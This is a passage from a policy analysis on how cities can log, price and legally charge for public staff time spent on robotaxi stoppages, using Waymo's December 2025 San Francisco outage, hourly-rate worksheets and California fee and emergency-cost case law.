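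When recording an incident's cause, crews should describe only what they saw and leave the diagnosis to others. On December 20, a firefighter could see a car stopped at a dark traffic signal but could not know whether it was waiting for a remote employee. The company's explanation should go in a separate field so that an analyst can compare it with the crew's account.

### When crews are too busy to write

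The log will be least complete on the busiest days, which matter most. San Francisco's fire department received 801 calls in the 24 hours from 8 a.m. on December 20, compared with a daily average of 507, and crews can't be expected to fill in forms between calls on such a day. A city can recover part of the record from data collected automatically. Phone systems store the length of each call, which is probably why San Francisco's hotline figures are so precise. Many ambulances and buses transmit their positions, which show where they stood still.

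For the rest, the city can ask crews about a random sample of calls within a few days of those calls, using radio recordings to prompt their memories. Suppose it had sampled 200 of the 801 fire calls and found that a robotaxi had interfered with six. That is 3 percent, which implies about 24 such calls in all, with a margin of error from roughly 10 to 50. Even that rough estimate would be useful, because the department can identify only three from its dispatch records. The sample must include calls that nobody linked to a robotaxi, because the missing cases are among them.

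Comparing two separate lists gives another estimate of how many incidents both missed. If one list contains *a* incidents, another contains *b*, and *m* appear on both, the true total is roughly *a* × *b* ÷ *m*. This is because the second list contains *m* of the first list's *a* incidents, so it probably contains a similar share of all incidents. In San Francisco, 32 reports came from 311 calls and 13 from other sources. These 45 reports covered only 42 incidents, which suggests that three were on both lists. The formula gives a total of about 139 incidents.

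Three matches are too few for a reliable estimate, since one more or one fewer would change it to 104 or 208. The method also assumes that an incident's being on one list doesn't affect its chance of being on the other. A long blockage that everyone reports makes the estimate too low, and the estimate is too high if residents and fire crews tend to notice different events. Still, the result is consistent with the city's view that it missed many incidents.

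Sampling also saves work in ordinary weeks. A department could ask for full entries on a few randomly chosen shifts each month and only a dispatch code on the others. Multiplying the average staff time in the sampled entries by the number of coded incidents then gives a monthly total. The sample should cover nights and weekends. The city should report disasters separately, because scaling up a sample that included December 20 would greatly exaggerate the cost of a normal month.

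### Company data and claims of confidentiality

Companies already have much of the information that cities lack. In November 2024 the commission adopted rules requiring trip-level incident reports that cover stoppages as well as crashes, according to Highways News' *California strengthens driverless reporting detail requirements*. But Waymo treats its stoppage data as confidential, so San Francisco cannot see where the cars stopped or for how long.

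The dispute began before the outage. In August 2023, San Francisco officials told the commission that Cruise did not disclose how long its unexpected stops lasted, while city records showed incidents lasting from minutes to hours. Cruise's response data is blacked out in the published slides, *Driverless AV Safety and First Responders* (City & County of San Francisco, 2023).

At a commission conference on January 9, 2026, Waymo's lawyer, Jack Stoddard, declined to give the number of stalled cars or a timeline, citing "trade secret" concerns, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). Three weeks later the company voluntarily disclosed the number of cars and stops, and the share of stops that ended without a retrieval. It added that this did not waive its claims over its quarterly reports or stoppage data in any other context. At a city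 hearing in March, Waymo representatives again declined to say how long disabled cars had obstructed traffic, and would not give the ratio of remote operators to cars.

SFMTA objects to these claims when they cover the number, duration and location of stoppages. It argues that stoppages happen on public roads and that a city cannot plan for an earthquake without knowing how a fleet behaves in an emergency. It has also asked for a list stating in advance which kinds of data are public, to avoid a new dispute over each report. In comments on other companies' annual reports, SFMTA proposed classifying every field as public, fully redacted or conditionally redacted.

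Waymo has a real commercial interest in withholding some of this information. A rival that knew how often Waymo's cars need help and how long they wait for it could estimate how good the software is and how many remote staff Waymo employs. That is a stronger reason to withhold staffing ratios than to withhold when and where a car blocked a street, which anyone standing there could have seen. The commission could publish each stop's place and duration after a delay and keep the software's diagnosis and the remote operator's actions confidential.

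How much the secrecy hurts a city depends on what it wants to charge for. A cost recovery fee is based on the city's own staff hours, so it doesn't have to account for stops that no public employee dealt with. A corrective tax on stoppages also has to count the cars that delayed other drivers and then drove off before anyone called the city, and only the company has a complete record of those.

The California Public Utilities Commission's proposed *Track 1A Decision* (2026), dated September 4, covers matters such as permit exemptions and airport access, but none of its headings concerns stoppage data. Barmann (2026) reported in *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle* that after Waymos added to traffic jams on July 4, Lurie contacted the state about what could be done.

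Company reports would still be incomplete even if the public could read them. According to The Frisc, Waymo told California's Department of Motor Vehicles about a collision with a raccoon but not about a six-car crash in January 2025 that killed a person in another car and damaged a Waymo. Government Technology notes that Tesla blacks out the crash descriptions in its public federal reports. Cities need their own logs partly to check what companies file.

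### California's reporting rules from 2028

SB 1246 will require robotaxi companies to record immobilized cars, obstructions, crashes, requests from emergency officials, and how quickly company technicians respond. From July 1, 2028, companies must send these records to the Department of Motor Vehicles every quarter. The department must publish quarterly summary statistics for each company and may share the records with the commission, according to the text published by GovBuddy. The first full quarter ends in September 2028, so the public is unlikely to see figures until late that year.

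Cities have no right under the law to the underlying records, and its reporting section does not require companies to state how much public staff time an incident took. The law also does not define "immobilization" or "obstruction", so one company might report every two-minute stop and another only cars that needed a tow. Companies must file in a manner the department accepts, so the department can prevent this by adopting the commission's 120-second threshold and requiring a start time, an end time and a location for every event. If the published summaries included totals by city, each city could compare them with its own log.

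In a fleetwide failure, companies will also have to tell local governments immediately where the affected cars are and what condition they are in. Such a list would have helped San Francisco on December 20. The Assembly Committee on Communications and Conveyance warned in July 2026 that an earlier version of the bill might overwhelm emergency staff with notices about minor faults. The final law applies only when a failure affects a "substantial number" of a company's cars in one jurisdiction, but gives no figure. Cities should save every notice, since it records the time and place of events that crews may be too busy to log.

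An earlier bill, AB 3061 of 2024, would have let public agencies with direct evidence of an incident file their own reports, according to LegiScan's *Bill Text*. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. SB 1246 has no such provision, so the state's statistics will depend on what the companies submit. A city that starts logging incidents before July 2028 will have its own figures to compare with the first official ones.

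## Turning staff hours and delays into money

Once a city has logged its crews' time, it can price an incident with one formula:

cost per incident = sum over roles of (hours × fully loaded hourly rate) + equipment + a share of fixed program cost

The fully loaded hourly rate is a worker's pay plus benefits, equipment and overhead, divided by the hours the worker is available. Small items such as uniforms and radios belong in that rate. A fire engine is easier to price separately, and the rate must then exclude it. Fixed program cost is what a city spends on handling incidents regardless of how many occur. For example, San José added a fire captain and a senior analyst in October 2025 just to run a new first responder fee, according to the city's budget. If a city paid one analyst $200,000 a year to log and bill 2,000 robotaxi incidents, each incident's share would be $100.

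### Building an hourly rate

The San Francisco Fire Department's *Fire Budget Submission FY27 and FY28* includes the worksheets behind its inspection fees, so anyone can recalculate the rate for a fire inspector. Every figure below comes from those worksheets except the 2,080-hour year, which assumes a 40-hour week.

| Step | Amount |
|---|---|
| Base salary | $188,891 |
| Premium pay, 10.29% of salary | $19,437 |
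| Benefits that rise with pay, 17.19% of the two lines above | $35,812 |
| Benefits at a flat amount per worker | $25,406 |
| Pay and benefits | $269,545 |
| Overhead: 12.34% for the department, 3.00% for central city services | $41,348 |
| Total yearly cost | $310,893 |
| Hours available, after 25% for leave and other nonproductive time | 1,560 |
| Fully loaded hourly rate | $199 |

Dividing the salary alone by 2,080 hours gives $91, less than half the true cost. Leave accounts for much of the gap, because the city pays for four hours for every three worked. Overhead also belongs in the rate. The San Francisco Controller's Office tells departments in *Fee Certification FY 2025-26* (2025) that a fee meant to recover full cost should include both a unit's own overhead and its share of central services. The rate leaves out the office space and supplies that the department's inspection worksheet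 adds, which would raise it to $259, because a firefighter moving a car uses neither.

The same percentages give approximate rates for a fire crew. The San Francisco Fire Department's *Fiscal Years 2025-26 and 2026-27 Operating Budget* (2025) lists a lieutenant at $177,266 and budgets an average of $168,378 for a firefighter-paramedic and $146,328 for a firefighter. Firefighters on 24-hour shifts work longer weeks than inspectors, so the calculation assumes 2,500 paid hours a year, of which 1,875 are available. The hourly rates are $157 for the lieutenant, $150 for the paramedic and $132 for the firefighter. An engine with one lieutenant, one paramedic and two firefighters therefore costs $571 an hour in staff. Using the inspector's 2,080 paid hours would overstate that cost at about $686.

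These rates are slightly high, because the budget separately deducts $25.1 million in step adjustments, about a tenth of the operations division's pay. They will also go out of date, because the firefighters' new contract raises pay by 3 percent a year for its first three years, according to the City and County of San Francisco's *Mayor Lurie signs legislation with firefighters union to support first responders*.

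*Public Safety Communications Dispatcher*, a job notice from the City and County Sheriff of San Francisco, lists a salary range of $111,826 to $142,740 for 911 dispatchers. Applying the inspector's percentages and hours gives $126 to $155 an hour. This estimate is rougher than the one for fire crews because civilian staff have somewhat different benefits.

Published hourly fees are a useful check on calculated rates. San Francisco's fire department charges $164 an hour for overtime services in 2025-26, a little more than the calculated rate for a lieutenant. The City of South San Francisco's *Master Fee Schedule FY 2025-26* sets $175 an hour for a police officer and $102 for civilian police staff. But an analyst has to confirm what each fee covers. The City of Sierra Madre's *Fire Fees* lists $75 for an hour of fire staff time on a film set and $258 for a chief officer on standby.

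Ambulance charges are an especially misleading measure of what a delay costs. San Francisco's fee schedule lists treatment with a ride to the hospital at $2,555 and marks that price as recovering 100 percent of the cost. But in a memo in the same document, the fire department projects that ambulance services will cost $149.4 million in a year and bring in $54.7 million, or 36.6 percent of the cost. Much of what the city bills goes uncollected because insurers pay less than the listed price. The $2,555 is also the price of a whole call, while a robotaxi that delays an ambulance adds only the minutes lost.

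### Pricing a crew that has to be on call

The hourly rate covers the time a crew spends dealing with a robotaxi, but it leaves out most of the cost of keeping a crew available, since firefighters spend much of a shift waiting. There are three ways to price that standby capacity, and for the same half-hour call they can produce figures from a few dollars to more than $2,000.

Marginal cost is the lowest: little more than fuel, or overtime if the call keeps the crew past the end of its shift.

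The average cost per call is far higher. Fire operations have a budget of $384.1 million for 2025-26, according to the San Francisco Fire Department's *Fiscal Years 2026-27 and 2027-28 Budget Overview* (2026). At the department's usual 507 calls a day, that is about $2,080 a call. This average is a poor estimate for most robotaxi incidents because it assigns the same cost to a five-minute stop as to a building fire.

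The third approach estimates when robotaxi calls would force the city to add a crew and what that crew would cost. Staffing a four-person engine all year takes 8,760 hours at $571 an hour, or $5 million. Adding an engine doesn't require another fire chief or a larger payroll office, so overhead should be excluded, which leaves about $4.3 million. The cost depends heavily on local pay. The City of Jacksonville's *Fire and Rescue budget request* (2026) lists 15 posts for an added engine, with $1.65 million in one-time costs and $571,500 in annual costs. The annual figure covers staff for only half the year, so a full year would cost roughly $1.1 million.

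A fire crew can't be out on calls all day, because it has to be available for fires. Suppose a city wants each engine busy no more than 20 percent of the time. Each engine then has 1,752 working hours a year, enough for about 3,500 half-hour robotaxi calls. Dividing $4.3 million by those calls gives about $1,200 each. This is more than four times the $286 that the crew's half hour costs at the loaded rate, because it also covers the time the crew spends waiting for calls.

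Robotaxis are far from creating a need for another fire engine in San Francisco. The city found six reported incidents on the Saturday before the December outage, a rate of 2,190 a year. On the day of the outage, three of the 42 incidents appeared in fire dispatch records. At that share, the fire department would have about 156 robotaxi calls a year, less than 5 percent of what one engine could handle. Even if the records missed most of the department's encounters with robotaxis, an hourly rate is the better price for now. A much larger fleet could change that, and a city planning for one should use the $1,200 figure instead of the hourly rate for the calls that push it over the threshold for another engine.

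The shortage may also be of ambulances. The San Francisco Fire Department's *Fire Budget Submission FY25 and FY26* (2024) equated a 15 percent cut with closing six engine companies for a year or removing 18 ambulances that each run 12 hours a day. One engine therefore costs about as much as three of those ambulances. At $4.3 million a year per engine, an ambulance hour costs about $330, close to the $350 calculated below from pay.

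Cities don't always add a crew when they need one. San José budgeted 14 firefighters for a new station, but the next year it cut the vacant posts by delaying the opening two years, according to the later City of San José budget. When a city does this, extra calls make residents wait longer for help, and that cost never appears in the city's accounts.

### What the December 2025 outage cost San Francisco

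The city's records of December 20, 2025 list few staff hours, so any total depends on assumptions about the rest. The low estimate below stays close to what SFMTA documented. The high estimate assumes that the city missed most incidents and uses the estimate of 139 from the comparison of 311 calls with other reports.

| Item | Low estimate | High estimate | Low cost | High cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
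| Dispatchers calling Waymo | 2.6 hours at $126 | 2.6 hours at $155 | $328 | $403 |
| Fire engines held up or moving cars | 15 minutes at $671 | 1 hour at $756 | $168 | $756 |
| Delayed ambulance | 40 minutes at $350 | 40 minutes at $378 | $233 | $252 |
| Blocked transit vehicles | 1 for 41 minutes at $200 an hour | 7 for 41 minutes each at $400 an hour | $137 | $1,913 |
| Officers at other incidents | 3 for 20 minutes each at $175 an hour | 129 for 30 minutes each at $175 an hour | $175 | $11,288 |
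| Staff answering 311 calls | 32 calls of 5 minutes at $102 an hour | 32 calls of 10 minutes at $102 an hour | $272 | $544 |
| Total | | | $1,313 | $15,156 |

The engine rates include an assumed $100 an hour for the vehicle, and the ambulance rates include an assumed $50. The high rates for both crews use the department's $164 overtime charge. The transit rates are assumptions, and the police and 311 rates use South San Francisco's fees in place of San Francisco's staff pay. The lengths of time are also assumptions, except for the dispatchers' calls, the ambulance and the one transit vehicle. The longer engine time in the high estimate is plausible because about eight of the 42 reports (a fifth) mentioned emergency services, while dispatch records identify only three.

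Waymo had 829 cars in the outage area that day, so the cost was between $1.58 and $18.28 per car, or between $0.82 and $9.51 for each of the 1,593 stoppage events. The costs were uneven, though. Most of the stops probably took up no public employee's time, while the one that held up the ambulance cost $233.

Even the high total is small for an evening that involved the mayor and led to a regulatory inquiry. The follow-up may well have cost more than the response. If San Francisco's staff spent 150 hours on the city's filings and the March hearing, that time alone would have cost about $30,000 at the inspector's rate of $199 an hour. An analyst should report this cost separately as oversight, because it would have been much the same if half as many cars had stopped and so is of little use for estimating the cost of one more stoppage.

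### Delay to passengers and drivers

The time that passengers and drivers lose should be totaled separately from the city's budget. A common method is to multiply the hours lost by an hourly value, usually a fraction of local wages. At an assumed $20 an hour, 50 passengers on the transit vehicle that was delayed 41 minutes would lose $683 worth of time, about five times the low estimate of the delay's cost to the transit agency. If all seven blocked vehicles each carried 50 passengers and were delayed as long, the total would be about $4,800.

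Drivers' delays are harder to estimate because Waymo hasn't said how long its cars stood still. If each of the 1,593 stops held up five drivers for two minutes, they lost about 266 hours, worth $5,300. At ten minutes each, the lost time would be worth $26,600. Drivers would have lost part of that time at dark traffic signals anyway.

### The value of emergency delay

A delayed ambulance can cost far more than its crew's wages, because the patient may die. To put a price on that risk, an analyst needs to know how much delay raises the chance of death and how much a government is willing to spend to prevent a death.

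To put a dollar value on reducing the risk of death, US federal agencies use the value of a statistical life, which is estimated from what people pay for small reductions in risk or the extra wages they accept for small increases. The US Department of Transportation's guidance sets it at $13.2 million in 2023 prices. This means, for example, that 100,000 people would each pay $132 to reduce their own risk of death by one in 100,000. The figure isn't a price on any particular person's life or a measure of the damages a court would award.

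The effect of delay is hard to measure because dispatchers send help fastest to the sickest patients, who are also the most likely to die. A simple comparison can therefore make fast ambulances look dangerous. Researchers avoid this problem by studying delays unrelated to how ill the patient is.

Marathons cause such delays by closing roads. Jena, Mann and colleagues (2017), in *Delays in Emergency Care and Mortality during Major U.S. Marathons*, studied Medicare patients in 11 cities hospitalized with a heart attack or cardiac arrest. Ambulance trips to the hospital took 4.4 minutes longer on marathon mornings. On marathon days, 28.2 percent of patients died within 30 days, compared with 24.9 percent on the same weekday in the five weeks before and after. The difference is 3.3 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.7 to 6.0. Multiplying this difference by $13.2 million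 gives an expected loss of about $436,000 per patient, with a range of $92,000 to $792,000.

That figure applies only to people with serious heart trouble. *Do Emergency Medical System Response Times Matter for Health Outcomes?* (Wilde, 2013) looked at a wider range of emergency calls in Utah and used the distance to the nearest ambulance base to isolate the effect of response time. Each extra minute raised deaths by 8 to 17 percent. If we assume that 1 percent of patients would otherwise die, each extra minute adds 0.08 to 0.17 percentage points to the risk of death, a cost of roughly $11,000 to $22,000 per call.

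Other evidence points to a smaller effect for most patients. Pons, Haukoos and colleagues (2005), in *Paramedic Response Time*, followed 9,559 patients in Denver and found no survival advantage, after adjusting for how ill they were, when paramedics arrived within the usual target of eight minutes. They did find one among higher-risk patients when help came within four minutes. The study had no source of delay unrelated to the patients themselves, so unmeasured differences between patients could have masked an effect. Still, the result is medically plausible, since a few minutes matter far more in a cardiac arrest than for a broken wrist.

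It would be a mistake to multiply Wilde's estimate by the 40 minutes that the San Francisco ambulance lost, which would give a cost of $420,000 to $900,000. The estimate comes from much smaller differences in response time, and the study gives no evidence that the fortieth minute of delay does as much harm as the first.

There is also no evidence yet that the delay hurt anyone. SFMTA's account omits the patient's condition and outcome, and whether a fire engine or a second ambulance got there first. Even if the patient had died, someone would have to show that an ambulance arriving on time would probably have saved them. The research gives an expected loss averaged over many delays. It can support a policy to keep robotaxis out of the way of ambulances, but it can't establish that one late arrival caused a death or how much to charge for it.

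The average is still useful for planning. Suppose robotaxis delayed 100 ambulances a year by one minute each. At $11,000 to $22,000 a minute, the expected loss would be $1.1 million to $2.2 million, while the crews' lost time would cost less than $600. A city that counted only wages would miss nearly all of the loss.

### Which inputs drive the total

Sensitivity analysis means changing one input at a time to see how far the result moves. Starting from the high estimate of $15,156 for the outage:

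| Change | New total |
|---|---|
| Raise every hourly rate by 10 percent | $16,672 |
| Count one blocked transit vehicle instead of seven | $13,516 |
| Assume officers spent 10 minutes on each of the other incidents instead of 30 | $7,631 |
| Count only the 42 incidents people reported | $6,668 |
| Price the three fire department incidents at $2,080 each | About $20,400 |

The number and length of incidents affect the estimate much more than the hourly rate does. Officers at unlisted incidents account for 80 percent of the gap between the low and high estimates. A city with limited time should improve its logs before it refines its pay calculations.

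An agency can easily charge for overhead twice. Sierra Madre bills at least one fire service at actual cost plus a 15 percent processing fee, which is reasonable if "actual cost" means only wages and benefits. But San Francisco's $199 hourly rate already includes 15.34 percent for overhead, so adding the same fee would charge the payer about $30 an hour more for administration the rate already covers. Hourly fees taken from another city's schedule often include overhead too, so adding a surcharge to them carries the same risk.

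Treating a rare event as typical causes a larger error. Multiplying the high estimate for December 20 by 365 gives $5.5 million a year. Doing the same for an ordinary day, with six incidents at that estimate's average of $109 each, gives about $240,000. That figure is only a rough guide, because the ordinary rate comes from a single Saturday. A better annual figure starts from ordinary days and adds bad days at the rate they occur. On June 8, another bad day in 2025, the city's emergency staff called Waymo's hotline five times and spent 38 minutes on the line without an effective response, which cost at most $98 in dispatchers' time.

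Mixing budget costs with harm to the public can distort a total just as badly. If an analyst added the expected loss for one heart patient to the high estimate for the outage, the total would be about $451,000, and 97 percent of it would be money that San Francisco never spent. A claim for the city's own expenses can include only as much of the $15,156 as the city's logs support.

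## Checking what the law lets a government charge

A city that has calculated the cost of its crews' time may still have no right to bill anyone for it. An official has to settle four questions, usually in this order: whether the state leaves the city any power to charge, whether the charge is legally a fee or a tax, whether a city may bill for emergency services, and whether each payer's bill matches the cost that payer causes. Most of the answers below come from American law, which differs from state to state.

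### Power to charge

Preemption means that a higher level of government bars a lower one from setting its own rules or charges. NACTO's *Robotaxis Aren’t Coming, They’re Here* (2026), a guide for city transportation officials, describes three common situations. Texas and Florida bar cities from regulating robotaxis. California handles permitting itself. Washington and Illinois are still working out rules that will probably give cities some authority. An official has to read the statute, because a ban on regulating may or may not include a ban on charging.

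The Texas Transportation Code's *§ 545.452* (2017) bars cities from imposing a "franchise or other regulation" related to the operation of automated vehicles. It also barred state agencies from doing so until the Texas Legislature rewrote it in 2025, though the City of Austin still quotes the earlier wording on its website. State agencies may now regulate, and companies apply to the state for authorization. According to the Texas Department of Motor Vehicles' *Automated Vehicles Regulatory Program*, companies must certify that they have given the state's public safety department a plan for dealing with emergency crews.

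The Texas section doesn't mention taxes or fees, so a city could argue that billing for a firefighter's time isn't regulation. That argument is weak if the city charges only robotaxis, since a franchise is itself a traditional way for cities to charge companies that use their streets. It is stronger if the city charges any vehicle that blocks a fire crew. Under a separate limit, state agencies may not discriminate against automated vehicles "with respect to road usage", so a mileage charge on robotaxis alone would probably need a new act of the legislature.

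California's utilities commission and Department of Motor Vehicles regulate robotaxis, and San Francisco's mayor has little authority over the vehicles, according to KQED's *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State to Tighten Autonomous Vehicle* (2026). In September 2026, San Diego's council unanimously asked the state to let cities decide whether and how driverless cars operate, according to Voice of San Diego's *City Council Wants a Say on Waymo* (2026).

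California's Vehicle Code also generally bars cities from imposing new taxes, permit fees or other charges for the privilege of using their streets. The legislature passed a separate law in 2018 to authorize San Francisco's tax on ride-hail trips. A city that bills a company for crew time isn't charging for the use of a street, but the company may well argue that it is.

Oregon came close to a stricter rule than either state's. Section 11 of the Oregon Legislative Assembly's *House Bill 4085* (2026), as introduced, barred any local tax or fee on a robotaxi network, even one that other businesses also paid, with an exception only for airports. Section 13 barred local taxes and fees "specific only to the operation" of autonomous vehicles or robotaxi networks. BikePortland's *A showdown looms over robotaxis on Portland streets* concluded from section 13's wording that Portland could still charge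 robotaxis a fee, because it already charges one on Uber and Lyft rides. Portland probably could not have done so under section 11, because courts usually apply the more specific provision when two conflict.

The League of Oregon Cities wanted the bill to do the opposite and require a road fee, because electric robotaxis pay no gasoline tax, according to BikePortland's *City Council cold on robotaxi bill as lawmakers set vote for next week* (2026). PolicyRisk's *OR HB4085 2026R1* (2026) shows that the bill was still in committee when the session ended on March 6. The Oregon Legislative Policy and Research Office's *2026 Legislative Summary Report* (2026) describes only what the bill "would have" done. Portland therefore still requires operators of autonomous vehicles to hold a permit and pay fees, under a rule that the city's transportation director considers outdated.

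Congress can preempt states as well as cities. Federal law already stops states from setting vehicle safety standards that differ from a federal standard on the same aspect of performance, but charging for a firefighter's time does not set such a standard. NACTO warned in early 2026 that proposals in Congress could take more authority from both states and cities. Officials should check what any such bill would preempt, because a ban on state performance standards would leave most charges in place, while a ban on any state or local law "relating to" automated driving could remove them.

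In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, the president signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court. The order can't cancel a state statute by itself, but a state planning a levy on AI companies should expect to defend it.

### Fee or tax

Whether a charge is a fee or a tax often determines who has to approve it. In California, a city council can adopt a fee by an ordinary vote, but a city tax needs voter approval. A tax for general purposes needs a majority of voters, and a tax for a specific purpose, such as funding the fire department, needs two-thirds. A state tax needs two-thirds of each house of the legislature. The District of Columbia doesn't require voters to approve taxes, so its council can propose a mileage charge openly as a tax.

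California's courts once defined fees broadly. In 1991 the legislature, by a simple majority, made companies that had contributed to lead contamination pay for screening and treating children at risk of lead poisoning. A paint manufacturer paid $97,825.26 for that year and sued for a refund, arguing that the charge was a tax. It won in two lower courts, which reasoned that the money helped children and did not regulate the company.

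In *Sinclair Paint Co. v. State Bd. of Equalization* (1997), the California Supreme Court unanimously held that a government may use its regulatory power to make companies pay for mitigating the harm their products cause, provided that there is a causal link between the products and the harm and the amount bears a reasonable relationship to the harm. The court added that a large fee regulates future conduct, because it gives companies a reason to develop safer products. The opinion relied partly on an earlier case in which Oakland charged liquor stores for hearings about nuisances near their premises. The court in that case approved fees on a business that "imposes an unusual burden on city services". That describes robotaxis fairly well, and under the 1997 decision a city with the power to charge them would have had a good case.

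Voters changed the rule in November 2010 by passing Proposition 26. It treats every charge that a California government imposes as a tax unless the charge fits a listed exception. Four of the exceptions for local governments could matter for robotaxis:

- a specific service that the government provides directly to the payer and does not provide to people who don't pay, up to its reasonable cost
- the reasonable cost of issuing permits and of investigations, inspections, audits and enforcement connected with them
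- the use of government property
- fines for breaking the law

None of the proposition's exceptions covers the general cost of mitigating harm, so a new charge like the one on paint manufacturers would probably be a tax. The lead charge is older than the proposition, and CDTFA, the state's tax agency, still lists it as a regulatory fee in its *Business Taxes Law Guide* (2026).

Proposition 26 also moved the burden of proof to the government. In the paint case, the justices had cited a rule that put the burden on whoever challenged a fee, and they left the company free to argue at trial that its bill exceeded the program's reasonable cost. Now the government has to show that its charge is probably not a tax, that the total is no more than needed to cover its reasonable costs, and that each payer's share bears a fair or reasonable relationship to the burden that payer creates or the benefit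 it receives. The logs and hourly rates described above are the evidence for the total.

Companies can also challenge how a government divides the total. In the California Court of Appeal's *Equilon Enterprises v. St. Bd. of Equalization*, Shell objected that the state made the gasoline industry pay about 85 percent of the lead program's costs, although by Shell's account paint caused most childhood lead poisoning. The state won because it needed only a reasonable basis in the record for its division. A city that divided its robotaxi costs by fleet size could face a similar complaint from a company with many cars and few stoppages. A division by staff time spent on each company's cars would be easier to defend.

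### Billing for emergency services

Under the free public services doctrine, American courts have generally held that a government may not sue a wrongdoer for the cost of ordinary emergency services unless a statute or regulation allows it. Even a city with the power to set fees therefore can't simply bill a company for a fire crew.

The leading case began on March 31, 1981, when four railroad tank cars carrying liquefied petroleum gas derailed near Flagstaff, Arizona. The city evacuated people from as far as a mile away, spent $41,954.81 on overtime, equipment, medical staff and food for the evacuees, and sued the railroad for the money. In *City of Flagstaff v. Atchison, Topeka & Santa Fe Ry. Co.* (1983), the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled for the railroad. The judges wrote that the cost of such services is to be "borne by the public as a whole". They did not decide whether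 the railroad had been negligent, because negligence would not have changed the result.

The court reasoned that taxes already spread the cost of emergency services, an arrangement it considered "neither irrational nor unfair". It added that companies and their insurers expect claims from injured people, who can't pass their losses on to the public, but not from the fire department. The judges acknowledged the economic argument for charging whoever can prevent an accident most cheaply, but they thought a legislature should decide, since it might have deliberately chosen to subsidize business by providing the service free. They also doubted that lawmakers needed a court to alert them to the problem, because the state and its cities already "feel the pinch when they pay the bill".

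That last reason is less persuasive for robotaxis in a state like Texas. The city pays for the crew, but the state has taken away the city's power to regulate the vehicles and loses little by leaving things as they are. This is a good argument to put to a legislature, but a court is unlikely to accept it because, under the doctrine, judges are supposed to wait for lawmakers to act.

The Ninth Circuit was predicting how Arizona's courts would rule, so its decision didn't bind any state's courts, but other courts have followed the same approach. A Georgia appeals court called the ruling "the seminal case" in the field. In 1986 a California appeals court stopped San Luis Obispo County from recovering the cost of policing protests at a nuclear plant. After an airliner crashed in Erie County, New York, in 2009, the county tried to avoid the rule by claiming only what it had spent "in excess of"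 its normal emergency services, including police overtime. In an article on the case for defense attorneys, the lawyers Bernstein and Aisen (2013) found that courts had consistently denied such claims. So San Francisco couldn't recover the cost of the December 2025 outage merely by showing that the evening was unusual.

The Flagstaff opinion lists four exceptions. The most useful is a statute or regulation that authorizes the charge. California, for example, lets public agencies charge drunk drivers up to $12,000 for the emergency response to a crash they cause. A local ordinance may be enough where the state lets cities pass one. *Expenses of other responding entities*, part of the City of West Point's municipal code, requires the city to recover its own costs after a hazardous materials emergency and those of neighboring agencies that helped. A robotaxi ordinance should likewise cover the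 costs of any county or transit agency crews that respond.

Governments can also recover costs when recovery is necessary to achieve a federal law's purpose, when they spend money protecting their own property, and when they remove a public nuisance. If a robotaxi damaged a city's fire hose, the city could sue for the damage like any other owner. The nuisance exception may not cover moving a stalled car. California's definition of a nuisance includes unlawfully obstructing a street, but the cases the Ninth Circuit cited involved things like polluted groundwater and abandoned bridge piers. The court distinguished those cases from the normal work of police and firefighters, which moving a stalled car resembles much more closely.

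### Proportionality and equal treatment

The strictest constitutional test of whether a charge is proportionate comes from land-use law. El Dorado County, California, required George Sheetz to pay $23,420 toward road improvements to get a permit for a small prefabricated house on his land. The county took the amount from a schedule based on the building's type and location, without estimating how much traffic his house would add.

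Under the U.S. Supreme Court's decisions in *Nollan* and *Dolan*, a condition on a building permit must have an "essential nexus" to the government's interest in how the land is used and "rough proportionality" to the project's effect. A condition that fails this test is an unconstitutional taking of property. California's courts had applied the test only to conditions that officials imposed case by case, but in *Sheetz v. El Dorado County* (2024) the Court held unanimously that it also applies to conditions that a legislature imposes.

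The justices left open whether a fee schedule for a class of projects has to be as precise as a condition on one property. Justice Gorsuch wrote that the test is the same either way. Justice Kavanaugh, joined by Justices Kagan and Jackson, stressed that the decision does not prohibit fees based on "reasonable formulas or schedules".

After the case returned to California, the appeals court upheld the fee in July 2025. According to Best Best & Krieger's *Court of Appeal Upholds Traffic Impact Fee Post-Sheetz*, the court held that a fee on a class of projects can be upheld if the government uses credible data and a reasonable method, and that the county didn't have to calculate the effect of each property. The state's supreme court then ordered the opinion depublished, so other California courts can't rely on it. The docket for *George Sheetz, Petitioner v. County of El Dorado, California*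 (2026) shows that Sheetz petitioned the U.S. Supreme Court again on February 9, 2026, and that the Court refused to hear the case.

The county still agreed to refund about $9.5 million to settle a separate lawsuit, which Hodges (2026) describes in *Sheetz after Sheetz*. A court had found that the county did not make the findings that state law requires every five years to justify keeping development fees. Hodges is Sheetz's lawyer and thinks the appeals court was too lenient with the county's formula. Whether or not that view is right, the settlement shows that a government with a defensible formula can still lose the revenue if it doesn't make the required findings.

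The Sheetz test will rarely apply to a charge on robotaxis. It concerns conditions on land-use permits, and Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Jackson, pointed out that it applies only if the government's demand would be a taking outside the permit process. The Supreme Court had already said in 2013 that taxes and user fees are not takings. But the test could matter when a company wants to build a charging depot. NACTO advises cities to use their approval of such sites to get data from robotaxi companies. If a city instead demanded payment for cars that stall across town, the company could argue that the demand had no connection with the depot. A fee for traffic at the depot's entrance would be much safer. Even a demand for data carries some risk, since trade secrets can count as property under the takings clause.

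Federal limits on state and local charges are looser outside land use. When a user fee falls on interstate business, the Supreme Court asks whether it fairly approximates the payer's use of what the government provides, is not excessive compared with the benefit, and does not discriminate against interstate commerce. The approximation can be rough, since in 1972 the Court accepted a flat airport charge of $1 for each departing passenger. The constitutional guarantee of equal protection usually requires only a rational reason for charging one kind of business and not another. A city could justify charging robotaxis but not Uber drivers on the ground that a robotaxi often has nobody in it who can move it.

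A 1952 law lets federal agencies charge identifiable recipients for services. In a 1974 case about cable television, the Supreme Court read that law to allow charges for the value a company receives, but not for benefits to the public at large, which Congress would have to fund through a tax. NHTSA would therefore struggle to use the law to bill Waymo for an investigation that mainly protects other road users. Congress can authorize broader charges, and in 1989 the Court upheld a statute that made pipeline operators pay for the federal pipeline safety program.

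### Charges on AI services sold online

States and cities that want to tax AI services have to consider the Internet Tax Freedom Act, which Congress passed in 1998 and made permanent in 2016. The act bars them from taxing internet access and from imposing "discriminatory" taxes on electronic commerce. A tax can be discriminatory if it applies to a service sold online but not to a similar service sold another way, or if the rate is higher for the online version.

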